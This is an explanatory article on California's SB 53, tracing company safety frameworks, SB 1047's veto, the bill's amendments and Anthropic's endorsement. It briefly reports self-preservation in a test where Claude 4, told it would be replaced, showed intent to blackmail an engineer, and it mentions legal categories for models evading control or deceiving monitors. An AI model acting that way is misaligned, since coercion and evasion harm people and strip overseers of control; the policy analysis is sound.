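# Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 and the writing of company safety frameworks into law

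## Company safety frameworks and the failure of SB 1047, 2023 to June 2025

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks from their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Earlier that September, Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, became the first major developer to endorse the bill. Anthropic had already kept such a plan voluntarily for two years, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plans too. The legislators were writing a practice that companies had created themselves into law, a year after a much stricter bill had failed.

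### What a safety framework does

The models in question are general-purpose systems like those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train them with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and other firms build them into products. Researchers call them foundation models, and the most capable at any given time are frontier models. That group changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples for March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Legislators need a stable definition, so they have mostly set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, usually 10^26 in the United States.

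A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The developer usually names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It tests its models against that threshold before release and at intervals afterwards, and commits in advance to specific safeguards for any model that reaches it. These are tighter security around the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and tighter limits on what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to wait.

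In practice, company frameworks are looser than the design. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), published by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve frameworks. Nine name capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), adopted in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and rewritten in October 2024, is the clearest example of how such a framework works. One threshold in the 2024 version is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic fully tests any new model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully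 tested, using versions without the safety training that could hide the model's abilities. If Anthropic cannot make the case that the model falls well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. It did roughly this in May 2025 when, as Bommasani and colleagues record, it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The policy's weak point is that the decision rests with the chief executive and an internal "Responsible Scaling Officer", who then share it with the board.

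### From one company's policy to the Seoul pledge

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Its original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous ability but give an attacker little that a search engine would not. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. The company left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

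In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if the company's models outran its safeguards. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete on safety. But Anthropic described the commitments as its current best guess, and its board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company had set up to choose some of its directors. A critic commenting later on a forum copy of the announcement pointed out that the policy therefore requires a pause only until someone changes it, though the critic thought other companies' policies were worse.

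Other developers and governments took up the idea within months. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) outlined their safety policies for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the method, which it called "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI wrote a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind wrote a Frontier Safety Framework. When the next summit met in Seoul in May 2024, these two and Anthropic's were the only detailed policies in existence, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

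Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name in it the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. On paper this was a stronger promise than most of the later laws would require, but it was voluntary. The signatories could let their approaches "evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly, and the text contained no penalty for a company that did nothing.

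Some companies that signed the pledge published no framework, or none that METR counted. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by March 2025, after the French summit, METR had found twelve published frameworks. Its December 2025 list did not include six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

### SB 1047 and the veto

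California first tried to turn the practice into law in the same year. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, which both houses had passed by 29 August 2024. As passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of those models.

Before training such a model, the developer had to meet three main requirements. It had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated state-backed attackers. It had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control. It also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, with requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. The developer then had to implement the protocol as written,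 put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

These requirements would have given the voluntary model the force of law. SB 1047 went further by setting the standard that a company's protocol had to meet. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The Attorney General could have sued for penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model,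 and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of covered models.

Most of the industry objected to SB 1047. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI argued that regulation belonged with the federal government, as ThePrint reported that August. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of the company's suggestions. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added "we are not certain of this", stopping short of an endorsement.

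Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by cost and size when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom 2024). He also objected that it ignored where a model was used, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. These objections conflict, since the first treats the bill as too narrow and the second as too broad. The second also fits poorly with the harms the bill listed, because a model that can guide someone through making a nerve agent is dangerous in any product. Finally, Newsom said that the rules were not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 partly addressed the last point, because a state agency would have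 revised the computing threshold by regulation every year from 2027, although the $100 million floor would have stayed in the statute.

Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejected the view that the state had no role in the matter. He announced the same day that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

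### The Working Group's report

Those advisers became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom asked three people to lead it: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They circulated a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and published the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

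The California Report on Frontier AI Policy calls for a "trust but verify" approach. It argues that because developers know more about their models than anyone else does, policy should draw on their knowledge, but outsiders must be able to check their claims. It cites the history of the tobacco and oil industries, where companies held damaging evidence internally and the public learned of it late. The report explicitly does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but some respondents still thought the comparison unfair, given how much the companies already published voluntarily.

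The report uses the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as a rough measure of how much companies published. The 14 large developers scored averaged 47% for disclosing information about risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publicly disclose their safety and security practices and their testing before release, with room to withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. They expect this to cost companies little, because companies already produce much of the material for internal use. They also address the concern that disclosure could become a substitute for safety, which they call "transparency washing", a borrowed term. They see transparency as only a means to accountability, one that often needs independent checking.

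That checking was and still is the hard part. Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests independent safety researchers would want to run, so the report proposes a legal safe harbour for them, similar to the protection for people who look for software flaws. Respondents to the draft pointed out that model evaluation was a young field with no agreed standards.

The passage on whistleblowers bears most directly on voluntary frameworks. Existing protections mostly cover employees who report violations of the law. A company that released a model without following its own published safety policy might take a clear risk without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it could be left unprotected. The passage suggests protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. SB 53 later closed part of the same gap by making the policy itself legally binding.

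The report recommends an incident reporting system for harm that occurs after release, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The report proposes starting with a narrowly defined set of harms and widening it with experience, because important cases tend to be hard to find in systems that collect everything. It also warns that compliance is low even in mandatory medical reporting systems.

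The question of which developers a law should cover had helped to defeat SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had built a highly influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also look modest by headcount, while a size test might cover a giant in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. (SB 53 would still use a revenue test, combined with a computing one.) The researchers also opposed using training compute alone. It is easy to measure and a developer can estimate it in advance, but it predicts risk poorly, so they would keep it as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. They found thresholds based on a model's measured dangers more promising. However, nobody can know those results until the model exists, which makes them a poor trigger for duties that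 begin before training, and it was unclear whose tests to trust. They thought the companies' own safety frameworks, which already tied thresholds to measured capabilities, might show a way to agree on which risks to track and how to test for them.

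## How SB 53 became a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, January to September 2025

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new bill carried over two parts of SB 1047: protection for AI company employees who report serious dangers, and a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. It did not yet require a safety framework. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener added the framework duty later, so the vote does not show what senators thought of it.

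Susan Rubio, another Democratic senator, joined Wiener on the bill, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by helping to draft it and campaigning for it. Encode is a youth-led group that works on AI safety. The Secure AI Project led a coalition letter that matched the bill's provisions to the Working Group's recommendations, and Economic Security California Action argued mainly for CalCompute.

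### The safety protocol enters the bill in July

On 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report, Wiener amended SB 53 to add a safety framework requirement. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a newsletter article on state legislation, suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead. Wiener's office said in a State Senate press release that the bill would write the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, so that they would all compete on the same terms.

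The 8 July text covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer had to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol", the term Wiener had used in SB 1047. It had to describe "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks, what it did to reduce them, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. But as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, the bill set no standard for the contents. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed the risks, and the bill left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

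On 16 July Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, most of which made the bill tougher. Developers would have to publish their capability thresholds and what they would do when a model reached one. They would also have to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed a threshold. The amendments lowered the number of casualties that made a risk catastrophic from more than 100 people to more than 50. But they also exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a figure that Anthropic had used in a policy proposal nine days earlier.

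The most important addition was an annual independent audit, starting in 2030. The committee's analysis argued that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher should not let students grade their own exams. It also acknowledged that few qualified AI auditors existed, which is why the bill gave the industry four years to train some. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. Reporting unclear passages was a good idea, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0.

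### The amendments of 5 September

Wiener rewrote much of the bill on the Assembly floor on 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he told the committee afterwards that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode said that the changes came out of negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders. Neither said who had asked for which change. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so the sponsors had good reason to settle with his staff before sending him another.

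The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen changes and presents them as a response to the bill's opponents. The table compares the main changes with the text the committee approved in July.

| Provision | Committee text, July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, including affiliates |
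| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Power to change which developers the bill covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Who has whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |

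The loss of the audits matters most because they were the bill's only routine outside check on whether a company followed its own framework. The rewrite also removed the words "in specific detail" and now required a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics. This left more room for general language, and no auditor would point out where it was too vague to test.

The September text replaced July's scale of penalties with a single ceiling of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity and no grace period. This cut the maximum for the worst violations to a tenth of what it had been, but a company that unknowingly published a document late could in theory pay 100 times more. Under the July text, the $10 million ceiling applied only to a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe more than once. The ceiling was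 $1 million for a first such violation, and $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk or an unknowing one that did. Unknowingly publishing a document late carried a penalty of up to $10,000, which a company could avoid on a first offence by fixing the problem within 30 days.

SB 53's penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue can be fined at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences, so a $100 million training run could have led to a first penalty of $10 million. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, would have capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

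The July text let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The September text instead has the Department of Technology send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and the definition changes only if legislators pass another law. This is awkward for Newsom, whose veto message had insisted that any framework keep pace with the technology. Another amendment stops cities and counties from setting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and overrides any such rule adopted since the start of 2025.

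Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The July revenue test would have exempted smaller developers completely, but the September text gives them a few basic duties if they train a model above the computing threshold. The central duty also became clearer. In July a developer had to "write, implement" and publish its protocol, and a court might have read "implement" to mean much the same as "comply with". By 5 September the text read "write, implement, comply with", and the penalty clause listed a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation.

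### Passage and signature

Because the floor amendments were extensive, the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee for a hearing on 11 September. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener how he knew that the bill would not stifle innovation, and whether malicious people would ignore it. Wiener answered that a disaster would bring a reaction much harsher than a transparency law. He also argued that the large developers can design their models to be harder to misuse, whatever the user intends. A representative of Anthropic, the only person there on behalf of a frontier developer, spoke in support. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

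The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. (The Senate's floor analysis gives 45 to 7, but staff printed it before the roll call was available.) The Assembly had greatly changed the bill that the Senate passed unanimously in May, so the Senate had to vote again. It accepted the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. This concurrence vote was the full Senate's first on the framework duty.

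The bill reached Newsom on 23 September 2025. He signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and it became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). CalCompute remained in the law, but only as a plan. A 14-member consortium is to design the cluster, but it cannot begin until the Legislature funds the work.

### Which developers and which risks the law covers

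The enacted text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Wiener told the committee that the law applies to any company that does business in California, wherever it is based.

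Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
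- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

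The July definition was wider in two ways. It covered models that assisted in a cyberattack, while the enacted definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The law would therefore seem not to cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal group directed the model step by step, however much damage it did. The July text also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text covers only harm from a single incident, so many smaller attacks would not add up to a catastrophe.

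The thresholds exclude single deaths and most of the harms people already associate with chatbots. When Dixon asked for worst cases, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said such cases might not fall within the bill's definitions.

### Transparency reports and incident reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The July text would also have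 required large developers to explain their decision to release the model and disclose any limits they placed on outside evaluators.

A developer can put all of this in the system card it already publishes. It may redact information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer also may not make them about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

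These reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. For models used internally, the enacted law requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The committee had argued in July that publishing these assessments was particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

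Frontier developers of any size must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the same office:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

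The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can add to its report later. Members of the public can report incidents too, but officials are required to review only the developers' reports. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year. It may also accept reporting under an equivalent federal standard, if one exists, in place of the state's.

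The first three kinds of incident are reportable only after harm has happened. The July version of the bill made theft of a model's weights reportable in itself. Under the enacted law, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model in full, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was later hurt as a result. This is a serious gap. Stolen weights are dangerous mostly because of what the thief may do with them, and a report made after that harm is too late to be an early warning. The fourth kind covers certain behaviour by a model, which is reportable before anyone is harmed.

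### Whistleblowers and enforcement

The whistleblower rules protect employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. The rules cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

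An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a demanding standard: it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

Contractors lost this protection in September, including outside testers and auditors, who may be among the first to see a dangerous result. The change came so late that Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still listed contractors among the protected groups on 13 September. Employees outside the safety team are better protected. A large developer that breaks its own framework now violates SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law already protects workers who report violations of law. This closes much of the gap in whistleblower protection that the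 Working Group had identified.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under the act for breaching their transparency and reporting duties. The act does not give the state power to stop a release.

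Without audits, the Attorney General has to learn that a company has broken its framework from the company's own documents, incident reports, members of the public or employees. Pursuing a case will also take staff. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired people for enforcement, and that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle the reports.

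## Why Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's floor amendments and four days before the Assembly's final vote. Anthropic (2025) gave its reasons in a post on its website and repeated most of them, often word for word, in a support letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the letter in its analysis for the 11 September hearing.

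Anthropic argued that Congress was moving too slowly and that SB 53 relied on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on technical mandates. It also liked that the bill would make existing practice compulsory while sparing small companies. It argued that without a law, competition would push developers to cut back their safety disclosures. This last argument matters most because it explains why a company would want the law to require something it already did by choice.

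### Congress and the lesson of SB 1047

Anthropic wrote that it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. In a New York Times essay on 5 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already urged lawmakers to require transparency from AI companies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He was arguing against a proposal in President Trump's budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate later rejected by 99 votes to 1. Congress did not pass a federal standard, so a state law was the only binding rule available. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) gave the same reason that October, writing that AI was moving so fast that "we can't wait for Congress to act".

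Anthropic's reservations about an earlier bill, SB 1047, also help explain the endorsement. In its post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Amodei told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He saw a good idea in it but feared that developers would have to comply with precise tests that soon went out of date.

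This criticism is only partly fair to SB 1047. The bill contained technical mandates, such as the shutdown requirement and a rule that operators of computing clusters assess whether customers intended to train a covered model. But each developer would have chosen its own tests. Rigid tests would more likely have come later, through the guidance and auditing standards of the proposed Board of Frontier Models. The larger difference between the two bills was SB 1047's release ban, which would have let a court overrule a company's judgement that its model was safe enough. Under SB 53, a court mostly has to decide whether the company published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework. Anthropic's post did not mention the release ban.

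Amodei gave a fuller account the next year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause serious harm autonomously, but it could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower, stricter rules. He added that few policymakers took the risks seriously at the time, and that transparency rules "felt like all that was possible". By 2026 he thought such rules were no longer enough.

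Amodei wrote this with hindsight, and it makes Anthropic's choices look more planned than they may have been. But it fits his statement to KQED in September 2025 that SB 53 could go further.

### Existing practice and small companies

Anthropic pointed out that it already published the RSP and detailed system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had "adopted similar approaches". Amodei made the same point to KQED and added that Anthropic had kept up its testing while growing quickly, so other large companies could too.

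The post then claimed that the bill would legally hold all covered models "to this standard". That overstates what SB 53 does, because the law sets no standard for a framework's contents. A company could comply with a much thinner document than the RSP.

Anthropic also welcomed the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it thought less likely to build powerful models. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. In the same statement, he wrote that SB 53 exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, which was an overstatement because smaller frontier developers still have some basic duties. He told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, and in later remarks quoted by Lawfare, he described such exemptions as a way to limit "collateral damage".

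### When dropping disclosure pays

Anthropic warned that without SB 53, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models became more powerful, but it did not explain how those incentives would work. An example with two companies and invented figures makes the argument easier to test.

Companies A and B both publish detailed safety frameworks and full test results, which costs each of them $20 million a year. A company that stopped would save the $20 million but lose $30 million from reduced trust, because some customers would put off buying and some researchers would refuse to work there. If only one company stopped, it could also release its models sooner and take customers worth $60 million a year in profit from its rival. The table shows the change in each company's annual profit, in millions of dollars, compared with both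 continuing to publish.

| | B carries on | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries on** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −60, B: +50 |
| **A stops** | A: +50, B: −60 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by stopping, whatever the other does. If B carries on, A gains $50 million by stopping. If B stops, A loses $10 million by stopping too, but $60 million by carrying on alone. The same is true for B, so both stop, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if both had carried on.

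The outcome depends on how much lost trust costs. If it costs more than $80 million (the $20 million saved plus the $60 million won), neither company stops, and there is no need for a law. If it costs less than $20 million, both companies profit when both stop. A law would then protect the public at the companies' expense, so they would have a reason to oppose it. The companies themselves gain from a rule that binds them both only if the cost is between those two figures, which is the case Anthropic's phrase "level playing field" describes.

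It is hard to know whether the real market was in the middle range in 2025. Anthropic's growth is evidence against strong pressure. Amodei reported that its annual revenue run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, while it was publishing more about its models' dangers than most rivals. Anthropic was careful to describe the pressure as something that could grow.

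There were some signs that voluntary disclosure could put more open developers at a disadvantage. In its analysis, the committee noted that system cards varied so widely in depth that they could make some models falsely appear safer than others. Anthropic had already run into this. In a test, its researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model showed an intent to blackmail the engineer. After Anthropic published the result, the committee cited it as one of its most troubling examples of AI misbehaviour. A developer that never ran the test, or never published the result, would have avoided that attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also reported, after the bill passed, that dozens of British lawmakers had accused Google of violating its AI safety commitments.

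### What a legal duty changes

Under SB 53, a company that stopped publishing would be breaking the law, but the fine is small. In the example, A gains $50 million by stopping, and a $1 million penalty reduces that to $49 million. If a court counted each missing document as a separate violation, it would take fifty maximum penalties to cancel the gain.

A single maximum penalty of $1 million is never more than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in under 18 hours. At the $7 billion run rate that Amodei reported, the penalty is about 0.014% of annual revenue, and Anthropic would take in that amount in roughly 75 minutes.

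So most of the deterrent has to come from other losses. A needs to expect at least $49 million of them before carrying on becomes the better choice, and more if it might escape detection. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, it would have to expect to lose $100 million in total when caught.

A lawsuit could supply part of that. Defending a case brought by the Attorney General would probably cost more than the fine, and the company might have to hand over internal test results and messages. The state has no auditors to look for violations, but the law protects safety staff who report them, which makes detection more likely.

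Damage to a company's reputation could be the most serious consequence of a violation. Before the law, a company that abandoned its safety policy could say it had changed its mind. Under the law, it might face a state lawsuit accusing it of breaking its published promises, which may matter to large customers. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the US Department of War worth $200 million, according to Amodei's October statement. Losing one contract of that size would cost 200 times the maximum penalty. But this deterrent works only if somebody notices the violation, and it will be weaker for companies that sell mainly to consumers.

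The law does much less about a company that cuts back openly. A developer can rewrite its framework to promise less, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In the example, A could replace its detailed commitments with a few general paragraphs on each required topic. It would save much of the $20 million, perhaps win some of B's customers, and stay within the law. A would lose more trust by having to explain the change, because customers and journalists could compare the two versions. This is better than letting companies drop commitments quietly, but it does not remove the incentive Anthropic described.

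The example also assumes that the law binds both companies equally. A newer rival with a very large model but less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework, so it could still win customers from A by spending less on safety and disclosure. Two of Anthropic's reasons therefore conflict, because the exemption that protects startups also limits the level playing field to the largest developers. The conflict may be minor in practice, since a company that can afford to train such a model will often pass $500 million in revenue soon afterwards.

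### The changes Anthropic still wanted

Anthropic ended its post with three improvements that it wanted to work on later.

1. **Scope.** It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It did not propose a replacement.
2. **Detail.** It wanted developers to describe their tests, evaluations and mitigations more fully. It said that sharing this kind of information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had strengthened its own work.
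3. **Updating.** It wanted regulators to be able to change the rules as the technology developed.

The second and third requests are odd, because Wiener had moved the bill in the opposite direction three days earlier. His 5 September amendments dropped the words "in specific detail" and the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope. Anthropic did not mention either change in its post or ask for the independent audits to be restored.

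The power the Attorney General lost would not have fully met the third request, because it covered only the definition of a developer, not the contents of frameworks or reports. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations may help more with the first request. The committee noted that training was becoming more efficient, so a dangerous model might need less computing power in future. It said the department could recommend criteria based on what a model can do.

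Anthropic's requests came too late to affect SB 53, because the Legislature had to finish with the bill that week. In its letter, as the committee printed it, Anthropic left out all three requests and said only that no major piece of legislation was perfect. Leaving them out was probably sensible, since reopening the text days before the deadline could have killed the bill. But it also meant that legislators deciding on SB 53 could not learn from the letter where Anthropic thought the bill was too weak.

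### What "first" means

A KQED article called Anthropic the first large AI company to back SB 53, and a photo caption in the same article called it the first major AI company to endorse landmark AI legislation in California. The first claim is well supported. The committee's list of supporters for the 11 September hearing has about fifty names, mostly advocacy groups and unions, and Anthropic is the only large frontier developer among them. The list also includes a few small AI companies, such as Elicit.

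The caption's broader claim needs qualifying, because the leader of another frontier developer had supported SB 1047 a year earlier. On 26 August 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted that it was a tough call but that California "should probably pass" the bill (Fortune, 2024). Five days earlier, Amodei had sent Newsom his hedged letter, which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported as support.

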